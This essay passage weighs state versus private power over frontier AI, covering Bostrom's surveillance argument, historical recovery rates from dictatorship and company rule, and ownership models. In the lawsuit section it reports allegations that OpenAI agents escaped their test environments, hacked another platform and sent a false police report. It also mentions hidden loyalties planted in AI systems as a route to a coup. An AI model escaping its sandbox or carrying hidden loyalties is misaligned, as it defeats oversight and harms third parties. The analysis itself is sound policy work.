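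A society can usually strengthen a restrained state when a danger appears, but officials who already have sweeping powers may not give them up. This is a reason to start with restraint even if the expected losses are the same under either approach, but only if the danger leaves enough time to respond.

### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom thinks there may be no time to recover from some failures. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far we have drawn white balls, which are helpful inventions, and gray ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

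His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in basic ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop every small group from acting, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The hypothesis covers several dangers, including weapons that reward whichever state strikes first. The part most relevant to the choice between state and private power concerns small groups. Its case for intrusive policing has five premises:

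1. Some future technology will let small groups devastate civilization.
2. A few people will want to use it for that.
3. Milder measures will not stop them.
4. Near-total surveillance would stop them, but only if states build it in advance.
5. The devastation it prevents is worth the risk of tyranny.

Bostrom treats the first premise as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He argues for the next three on the assumption that such a technology appears. He does not defend the fifth, and says the overall balance depends on matters outside his paper.

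**Will such a technology appear?** Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, the secret would have spread, and extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

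In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. An imagined history is not evidence of a trend, and inventions also improve defenses. Bostrom can answer that a single exception would be enough. But "at some point" could mean next year or five centuries from now, and a government needs some idea of the date before it puts cameras in every home.

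**Would anyone use it?** Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. This premise is hard to deny, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons. How much it matters depends on how many people have the means. If only 10,000 specialists could use the technology, and they were typical of humanity, a rate of one in a million would mean about a 1% chance that any of them would want to use it this way.

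Bostrom doubts that a milder measure, improving people's motives, would help much. A technology that lets each user kill at least a million people might as easily let each one kill ten million, a hundred million or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of potential attackers reduces that number by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three to six orders, halving lowers the risk by about 5% to 10%, which matches his own figure.

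The same reasoning gives a more hopeful result for controlling access. Reducing the number of people who can use a technology from 8 billion to 10,000 is a cut of nearly six orders of magnitude. One of Bostrom's own proposals is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own machines. He objects that access controls fail when the ingredients are everywhere, as in his story about glass and batteries, and that technologies usually get easier to use. Both objections are fair, but controlling a few suppliers could still delay a large set of dangers by years, probably including many that require a frontier AI model.

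Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", a surveillance system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send the police. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost roughly 1% of world output. It would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose it caught 99% of the 8,000 would-be attackers each year and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every real attacker, and still miss 80 attackers. That might be a good result if each attacker could destroy one city, but the system would be close to useless if one attacker could release a plague that kills billions.

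The officers and officials would be a danger too, since some could belong to the same small minority. Surveillance within a country also doesn't stop its government from attacking another. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on strong governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their people. He thinks better domestic control might make such wars more likely unless the world also had a reliable way to settle disputes.

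If one plague could start anywhere, surveillance in most countries would not be enough, so Bostrom adds strong global governance. Either a powerful international body or one dominant country would have to be able to compel every state to watch its citizens. His full remedy would remove two of the main ways out of a tyranny, because people would have nowhere to flee and no outside rival would remain. He acknowledges the danger, writing that if a sufficiently bad ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

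Bostrom and Caplan had already disagreed about this in correspondence. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the problem is that it might later decay. Bostrom also thought an AI breakthrough might let one country dominate the others by force. Caplan considered this highly implausible because rivals would soon obtain the same technology. That reply is weaker if AI speeds up AI research.

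Bostrom argues that a state might have only days or hours of warning before an attack, for example when a blogger explains how to misuse a new laboratory result, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could search the recordings, and software would hide whatever investigators did not need. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic.

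A system prepared in advance for a crisis, which several bodies must agree to activate, is the best answer to the advice to start with restraint and strengthen the state later. But a bad government could use the system too. The need for agreement protects people only while those bodies remain independent, and rulers who consolidate power usually take them over early. A government that controlled the courts and the legislature could activate the system legally.

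**Is it worth the risk?** The recovery model can make this premise more precise. If the disaster is failure A and the tyranny is failure B, then at a discount rate of 0.1% the tyranny is about ten times as bad as the disaster. The system is then worth building only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about ten times as much as it raises the chance of tyranny. If the disaster could itself lead to tyranny, as in the last column of the earlier table, the required ratio falls to about four.

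The answer changes if the disaster is extinction, which would lose 10 units a year forever. The recovery rate would be zero and the total loss 10,000, five times the loss from B. The system would then be worth building as long as it raised the chance of tyranny by less than five times as much as it lowered the chance of extinction. Some people would reject that comparison because they think endless tyranny is worse than extinction, and Caplan says it may be.

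The argument for total surveillance is much stronger against a technology that could kill everyone than against one that meets Bostrom's threshold. Losing 15% of humanity would be the deadliest event in history, but almost 7 billion people would survive, about as many as were alive in 2010. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action. But he warns that people who claim to know this have often been wrong, and that much of the killing in the twentieth century began with a movement convinced that some great danger justified any sacrifice.

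## How countries have recovered from dictatorship, private rule and state collapse

The recovery rates used so far are invented. Political scientists have collected enough cases of dictatorship to estimate real rates. Few companies have ruled large populations and few states have collapsed completely, so the evidence on recovery from either comes from a handful of cases.

### How long dictatorships last

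*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) presents data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group leaders come from. By this definition, Iran had two regimes between 1925 and 2010, one under the Shahs and one under the clerics. The succession from one Supreme Leader to the next did not count as a new regime.

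The median regime lasted 14 years. If its chance of ending were the same every year, that chance would be (ln 2)/14, or about 5%. But more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another dictatorship. The median unbroken stretch of autocracy, whoever was in charge, lasted 23 or 28 years, depending on which of two other datasets is used to identify democracies. That implies a recovery rate of only 2.5% to 3% a year, about half the rate at which individual regimes ended.

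Juntas, in which officers rule collectively, had about a 13% chance of losing power each year, compared with about 2% for monarchies. Juntas were also the only type of regime that led to democracy more often than to another autocracy. Democracy was least likely to follow when one man had controlled both policy and appointments.

The way a regime ended also made a large difference. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that lost an election or changed the rules themselves. Geddes and colleagues did not control for other differences between countries, and rulers may be more willing to negotiate where democracy is already likely. But only 27% of rulers escaped exile, prison and death when a new dictatorship replaced their regime, compared with 60% when a democracy did. Rulers therefore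 have a reason to negotiate a move to democracy, but only if they expect to lose power.

### Democratic U-turns

A country that was recently a democracy may recover faster, because many of its judges, party organizers and journalists are still there. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, looked for such recoveries in V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. They counted a turnaround when a country's score fell by at least 0.1 and a rise of at least 0.1 began within five years of the end of the fall. Of 204 completed declines between 1900 and 2022, 98 turned around, or 48%. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 did, or about 70%. The version published in 2025, with one more year of data, puts the overall rate at 52%.

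Some of these countries were autocracies throughout, becoming harsher and then milder. In January 2025, Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem looked only at declines that began in democracies. Since 1994, democracy had broken down in 41 of the 49 such cases with a known outcome. It later returned in 54% of those breakdowns. In the successful cases, on average, the decline stopped within about four years of starting and reversed within about six.

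With the possible exception of Bolivia, they found no democracy that had returned to its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years. They conclude that autocratic rule becomes harder to remove with time. This may be right, but part of the pattern could arise because fragile regimes end sooner and leave the durable ones behind. If there were equal numbers of two kinds of regime, one with a 13% chance of ending each year and the other with a 2% chance, the average chance would start at 7.5%. After 20 years, about nine in ten of the survivors would be of the durable kind and the average would have fallen to about 3%, although no regime had become harder to remove.

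The counting rule also excludes some late recoveries. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and gave way in 1983 to a democracy that still exists. This recovery doesn't count as a turnaround because six years passed between the fall in Argentina's score and the rise.

Hungary is now a test of the ten-year pattern. In April 2026 voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power, though Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) leaves open how far they also rejected his model of government. With 99% of the votes counted, his opponents had 138 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). That is enough to amend the constitution that Orbán rewrote to consolidate his power. It will take years to learn whether Hungary regains its earlier level of democracy, but the election shows that a ruler can lose even after reshaping the courts, the state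 media and the electoral system.

### Recoveries that did not last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, think optimism about U-turns is dangerous. They considered only countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and checked whether each then went five years without losing more than 0.05 on V-Dem's index. Most recoveries before 1994 passed this test. Of the 21 since then, five were too recent to judge and only two passed, in Mali and Malawi. Both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The article's percentages do not quite match its counts of cases, but the mismatch is much too small to explain the contrast between the two periods.

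Bianchi and colleagues identify three obstacles to restoring democracy. Autocrats leave loyal officials behind, as in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal has obstructed the government that voters elected in 2023. New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed, promised democratic reform and then began to restrict the opposition himself. Finally, foreign governments now put less pressure on rulers to democratize and spend less on helping those who try.

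A fall of 0.05 is small, so a country can fail this test and still have a government that voters can remove. Researchers making such counts can also judge the same country differently. In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) found that only four of 25 countries whose elected governments had eroded democracy since 1990 had fully recovered, and that only Sri Lanka's recovery had lasted more than five years. But Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as an example of failure. Its president won the 2015 election by promising to limit his own powers, then tried in 2018 to make his defeated predecessor prime minister.

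Relapses matter because the recovery-rate model assumes that a society leaves a failure for good. A country that leaves dictatorship at a rate of 10% a year and falls back at the same rate will spend about half its time under dictators.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants trading with Asia. Its private army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and a larger alliance at Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which it used to pay soldiers to conquer more people it could tax. In 1796–97 the Company spent about four-fifths of its Indian revenue on its military. Its army eventually became larger than the British Crown's, according to the Victorian Web's review of William Dalrymple's history of the Company.

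Drought struck Bengal in 1769, and between one million and ten million people starved, according to *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012). The East India Company kept collecting taxes, and Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported to its directors that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, even though at least a third of the inhabitants had died. The people of Bengal could not vote in the Company or stop it through any court.

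Parliament intervened after the East India Company ran short of money and asked for a loan in 1772. Parliament then took 85 years to remove the Company from government.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the Company money; the Regulating Act created a governor-general with a council, and a Supreme Court in Calcutta |
| 1784 | Gave a government board control over the Company's political, military and tax decisions |
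| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India |
| 1833 | Ended its commercial business but left it to administer India |
| 1858 | Replaced it with direct Crown rule, after a large rebellion in 1857 |

One reason for the delay was that men who had grown rich in India bought seats in Parliament and the support of other members, as the Lowy Institute notes in its review of Dalrymple. Another was fear of the state. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a bill to put the Company under commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents argued that whoever controlled the Company's jobs and money could use them to control Parliament, and the House of Lords rejected the bill. Hastings's trial for corruption and cruelty lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal.

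These reforms made the Company's officials answer to ministers in London, and through them to the small part of the British population that could vote. For the people of India, the reforms mostly meant a new ruler. Indians also paid for the change, because Parliament had the Company's dividends paid out of Indian taxes from 1833 until the Company dissolved in 1874. Famines continued under the Crown. More than five million people probably died in the one that began in 1876, and up to three million in Bengal in 1943.

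Bengal's recovery took 93 years from 1765 if recovery means the end of private rule, and 182 years, until independence in 1947, if it means a government the people could remove. India has had no famine on the scale of the 1770 one since independence, which the economist Amartya Sen attributes to elections and a free press. Other things also changed, including farming and transport, but his explanation fits the contrast with 1770, when starving people could not threaten anyone's hold on office.

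### Standard Oil

Americans curbed a powerful company at home much faster. By about 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined around 90% of the country's oil, and it used its size to get secret railroad discounts that smaller rivals could not match. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890. Ohio's highest court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the group in 1892, but the owners reorganized under New Jersey's looser laws. The journalist Ida Tarbell began exposing the company's methods in a magazine series in 1902. The federal government sued in 1906, and the Supreme Court broke the company into 34 parts in 1911.

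Standard Oil had tried to influence politicians. In 1908 newspapers published letters showing that it had paid a sitting senator, Joseph Foraker, and his Senate career soon ended. The company did not control the courts, voters or the press, and it had no soldiers. People in Bengal had none of these protections.

The remedy was still late and incomplete. New oil fields and new competitors had already cut Standard's share of refining to about two-thirds by 1911. Its shareholders received shares in every successor company, and Rockefeller became richer as those shares rose in price. But no single office could set terms for most of the industry anymore, which may be enough of a recovery when a company's power comes from its market share.

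### Somalia before and after 1991

Somalia's government collapsed in January 1991, when rebels drove out the dictator Siad Barre. The economist Peter Leeson's *Better Off Stateless* (2007) compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of Barre's rule with the same measures from 2000 to 2005. It found that 14 had improved, whereas Hobbes would have expected life to get worse.

| Measure | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
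|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| People with access to sanitation | 18% | 26% |
| People with access to safe water | 29% | 29% |
| One-year-olds immunized against measles | 30% | 40% |
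| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrollment | 13% | 7.5% |
| Income per person | $836 | $600 |

The other improvements were in tuberculosis immunization, measles deaths, birth weight, and the numbers of doctors, radios and televisions. Leeson considers the fall in income uncertain because he thinks the earlier figure was too high. He concludes only that having no government can be better than having one like Barre's, which tortured opponents, seized property and spent very little on health or education.

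The choice of years helps his case. The comparison leaves out the 1990s, including a famine in 1991–92 that killed more than 200,000 people. It also starts from a low point, since Barre was already fighting a civil war in which his air force bombed the city of Hargeisa in 1988. Someone who lived through the whole period might reasonably deny that the state's collapse had made them better off.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the lack of a government. Mobile phones spread across Africa in these years, foreign agencies ran much of the immunization, and Somalis abroad sent home large sums. Benjamin Powell, Ryan Ford and Alex Nowrasteh partly answered this objection in 2008 by showing that Somalia had improved relative to other African countries on several measures. But parts of Somalia did have rulers. Somaliland in the north had its own government and police, and elsewhere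 clan elders settled disputes under customary law. Some of the data are also hard to believe. In Leeson's figures, the share of babies with low birth weight fell from 16% to 0.3%, far below the rate in any rich country.

Somalia has recovered slowly. A permanent federal government took office only in 2012, and it relied on African Union troops to fight the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Another famine killed about 258,000 people between 2010 and 2012, partly because al-Shabaab kept out aid agencies and no state was able to overrule it.

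Collapse was far deadlier in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, estimated that 5.4 million more people died there between 1998 and 2007 than would have at the average African death rate, mostly from disease and hunger. The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, objected that the Congo's death rate was above that average even before the war. A higher baseline reduces the estimate for the later years by about two-thirds, but the toll was still probably well over a million. Several neighboring countries sent armies into the Congo, partly to control its minerals, so the lack of a working state exposed people to foreign rulers as well as local ones.

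### Nuclear weapons under state monopoly

The United States has kept nuclear weapons almost entirely in the hands of the state. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of the country's plutonium, enriched uranium and bomb factories, and put a civilian commission in charge of them. Companies could run the factories under contract. In 1954 Congress let private firms build power reactors, but it has never let them own nuclear weapons.

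Much of the harm came from secrecy. The act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and anyone who disclosed it to harm the country could face the death penalty. Officials also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Doctors working for the bomb program had injected 18 patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, and in a 1947 memo the commission told staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might cause lawsuits or upset the public. The commission also assured people living near the Nevada test site that fallout was not dangerous. Congress did not apologize or begin paying some of the victims until 1990. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout might cause tens of thousands of thyroid cancers across the country.

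The monopoly also came to give the president the authority to launch a nuclear war without anyone's consent. This authority grew out of Truman's decision to reserve the use of the bomb for himself, mainly to keep it from the generals. During Richard Nixon's last days in office in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House, though his legal authority to do so was doubtful.

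Nixon could have ordered the destruction of Moscow, but he could not use the bomb to keep his support in the Senate, and he resigned. Democracy seems to have outlasted the nuclear monopoly mainly because nuclear weapons are of little use for controlling a country from within. Nobody can use them to find dissidents, guard prisons or count votes, or drop one on a city they want to govern. The president still needed taxpayers, soldiers and engineers, and Congress still controlled the money. Public anger about fallout also helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet tests above ground.

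Nuclear weapons have not saved other governments from their own people either. The Soviet state had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. South Africa's white minority government built six bombs, then dismantled them before it gave up power. The American record shows that a democracy can survive a state monopoly over a weapon, though with considerable damage to government honesty and public health. That lesson is of limited use for AI because AI, unlike a bomb, could replace the police and officials a ruler depends on.

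### How far the past is a guide

These records can include only failures that people survived to describe, and they cover too short a period to include a thousand-year dictatorship. The cases of private rule and collapse are even less representative, because people remember the East India Company and Somalia for being extreme. Changing conditions limit even the better data. In 2025, V-Dem counted 44 countries becoming less democratic and 18 becoming more democratic, so a recovery rate from the 1990s may be too optimistic today.

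Many recoveries also depended on outsiders. Allied armies restored several of the European democracies that count as U-turns in the 1940s. The East India Company could be removed by Parliament because Parliament ruled a richer and stronger country than the Company did. Somalis lived partly on money from relatives abroad. After a worldwide failure, there would be no outsiders to help, so the recovery rate could be much lower than any of these figures.

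A ruler with AI soldiers that never deserted would have much less reason to bargain with anyone inside the country. Elections would be less affected at first, since voters can remove a government as long as it still counts their votes honestly. Private owners might also become harder to remove if they no longer needed the kind of financial help the East India Company needed from Parliament in 1772. Rulers and AI companies still depend on other people, so historical recovery rates are a reasonable guide to the next few years. Those rates probably overstate the chance of recovery from a government or company that no longer depended on other people.

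## Ways of owning and controlling frontier AI compared

Who owns frontier AI and who can overrule the owners will partly determine whether rulers and AI companies keep depending on other people. Proposals range from leaving the companies alone to having the government build the most capable models itself. The order below, from least to most state control, is rough because a government that owns non-voting shares, for instance, may have less control than one that only issues orders.

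| Arrangement | What it mainly protects against | What it mainly risks | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing private companies | Abuse by officials | Harm to people who are not customers | Pass a law |
| Lawsuits | Harm that companies cannot defend in court | Sweeping orders based on a judge's forecast | Appeal, or change the statute |
| Regulation | Dangerous products and secrecy | Capture and selective enforcement | Amend or repeal the rules |
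| A public developer beside private ones | Dependence on a few companies | Official influence over a widely used model | Cut its budget |
| Government shareholdings | Private concentration of wealth | A regulator that profits from what it regulates | Sell the shares |
| Open global investment | Seizure by one government | Companies that are hard to take over in an emergency | Break treaties and buy out foreign owners |
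| Orders, contracts and export rules | Dangerous releases | Arbitrary punishment of companies | Withdraw the orders, or persuade a court to block them |
| Nationalisation or a single project | Private control of decisive technology | Dictatorship | Sell or split the project, if its controllers allow it |

### Markets and lawsuits

Adam Thierer defends competition in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which firms try out rival ideas and customers decide which ones work. Officials do not have to choose the best technology in advance, and they do not control it afterwards.

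The weakness of a competitive market is that a company may be able to act cautiously only when it is ahead. Anthropic, for example, retreated from its pause commitments, and the law firm Cravath (2026) notes that the change applies when the company believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The government can easily replace this kind of market with something stricter because it keeps all its legal powers, but doing so gets harder if one company pulls far ahead or the companies capture the legislature.

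People can also sue a company that harms them, and some plaintiffs now want courts to stop harm before it happens. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

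The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Other agents allegedly got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint also quotes AI companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover.

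California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, and in 2023 the state's supreme court accepted a similar loss as grounds to sue in a doctors' association's case against an insurer. Deciding what a court should order is harder. The July escape is a good reason to make OpenAI secure its tests, but banning all new models requires a judge to predict what they would do. A ban would also not bind foreign developers or American ones that the nonprofits did not sue.

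Lawsuits may influence AI companies even before a court rules. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the court in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after the September filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The suit may have contributed, though the July escape gave OpenAI a separate reason to pause, and the company still decides which safeguards are enough. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, asking courts to forbid it to develop self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

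### Regulation and a public developer

Europe's regulations are more demanding. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can require a company to withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

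A fine set as a percentage of revenue is much harder for a large company to ignore than a fixed sum. Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). On revenue of that size, the maximum European fine would be about $1.4 billion, or 1,400 times the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53.

The AI Act also restrains governments. It bans some kinds of social scoring and tightly limits live facial recognition by police in public places. But it exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, which are the uses most relevant to a coup.

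The United States has no comparable federal law. An executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to show the government new frontier models before release, but does not require it. States have gone further. Faegre Drinker's briefing for a single month, *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), covers activity in New York, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut. A company may therefore face several sets of binding state rules while its dealings with the federal government depend on who is in office.

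A government could also build AI itself and let people choose between its models and private ones. Switzerland has tried this on a small scale. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model that anyone can download, along with details of how they trained it. Apertus was much less capable than the best private models, which cost far more to build.

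In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders suggest a quicker way to get a public developer. They argue that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to put humanity's interests first, but that market incentives then co-opted both companies. If investors abandoned the two, the government could take them over and align their models with democratic values. Google and Meta would presumably stay private, so nobody would have to use the government's model. Investors had not abandoned Anthropic by November, when they bought $81 billion of its shares.

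A public developer would give officials their own engineers, so companies would find it harder to mislead the government. Officials might also use the developer's model to spread their views, as some governments use state broadcasters. That would do limited damage while people could easily switch to another model, but much more if the public model were free and drove the other developers out of business.

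### Government shares and global investors

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public own half of the largest AI companies, which would hand over the shares as a tax. Trump administration officials also discussed taking stakes in AI companies in June 2026. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Trump hinted he liked the idea, while David Sacks, until recently his chief AI adviser, warned against it.

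The idea has precedent in the US, where the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. An article in Fortune (2026) also cites a contested Cato Institute estimate that the White House has stakes in 20 private companies. But as of June, most AI companies were losing billions of dollars a year, so buying their shares could amount to what Fortune called "a bailout in a blazer". A tax paid in shares avoids this problem because the government pays nothing for them.

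The more lasting problem is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to restrain. If it owned half of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and blocking a dangerous model cut the company's value by 10%, the Treasury would lose $75 billion. Non-voting shares would keep officials out of the boardroom but would not remove the incentive to regulate lightly. An independent fund that paid dividends to citizens would weaken that incentive, though voters might then dislike strict regulation too. The government could also sell the shares later, perhaps to its allies.

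Public ownership also does not guarantee public control. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues from the left that elites could keep control of a company the public formally owned. It counts workers whose jobs AI threatens among those with the most at stake.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership across the world instead. One or more companies, probably American, would build AGI and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including rivals such as China. A single country might own up to 20%. The host government could still regulate the companies, block unsafe products and even halt development, but it would promise not to seize them. Treaties, legal devices and data centers in several countries would make that promise harder to break. Bostrom thinks rivals who own part of the first AGI will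 have less reason to race to build their own.

He argues that this would be fairer than an American national project, and uses the Gini coefficient to compare them. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If a fraction f of the world's people share something equally and the rest have none of it,

Gini = 1 − f.

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so a project they shared equally would have a worldwide Gini coefficient of about 0.96, where 0 is perfect equality. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

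The calculation is little help in judging accountability. Poor Americans have the same vote as rich ones in an election, but shareholders vote in proportion to what they own. Bostrom also allows for different classes of share, which carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each in his illustration. If a company had 900 million shares of the first class, 90 million of the second and 10 million of the third, the owners of the third class would hold 1% of the shares and about 85% of the votes. He says votes should ideally be widely spread, but founders usually prefer to keep control.

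The plan's protection against seizure may also be weaker than it looks, because a government that can halt a company's products can extract a lot from it without taking any shares.

### Control without ownership and the June 2026 order

Governments can control AI companies without owning them, through orders, contracts and export rules. The Cairo Review calls this soft nationalization and expects it to advance in stages. A government would first demand information about models and computing power. It would then require permission for some training runs or releases, and later tie the companies to the military through classified work and priority access to chips. Full nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

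The June 2026 order barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both off for everyone. This moved the United States from the first stage towards the second. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On June 30 it lifted the remaining controls.

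The government got several commitments from Anthropic in return for lifting the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government research. It trained a new filter that, more than 99% of the time, blocks the technique Amazon had found, but the filter also stops more harmless coding requests.

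Some of this probably made the public safer. But Congress had not voted on the terms, and Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse them. It was preparing to sell shares, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at will. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute made the process transparent and fair. The same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request.

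The executive can easily remove this kind of control and just as easily restore it, and foreign governments have no say in either decision. Some European lawmakers called the American power over access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. The Cairo Review adds that such interventions make open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear being cut off.

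Even a very strong state like China may choose not to own its AI companies. Beijing already steers them through Communist Party channels, licensing, purchasing and the allocation of computing power. According to the Cairo Review, a takeover could drive away the engineers and stifle the competition that made the companies useful, so Beijing has little reason to attempt one.

### A single Western project

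Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. He expected the American government to take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a nominally voluntary joint venture with the companies. He compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and thought that no start-up could protect the technology from Chinese spies. He also warned that a private chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. The state, by contrast, has a chain of command, and laws and courts have restrained it for more than two centuries. He argued that a large and secure lead over China would give the project time to make its systems safe.

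Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion. It accepts that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, which can lead them to neglect safety. But regulation could also reduce racing, and competition has some safety benefits. Rivals examine each other's systems and may publish safety research or build safer products to look more responsible.

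A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Combining the West's computing power might enlarge the American lead, allowing the United States to slow down at the most dangerous point. However, China might combine its own resources in response, or try to delay the American project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A single project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

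Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can give more attention to one project than to each of several. These conditions would make it easier to keep exclusive access to the best systems or to plant hidden loyalties in them, two of the routes to an AI-enabled coup.

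The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. Forethought thinks these rules would be less robust than competition. A company that refuses to sell its best model loses customers to its rivals, but the people who run a monopoly can change the policy.

On security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Suppose that spies make one attempt on each of three companies, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

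1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

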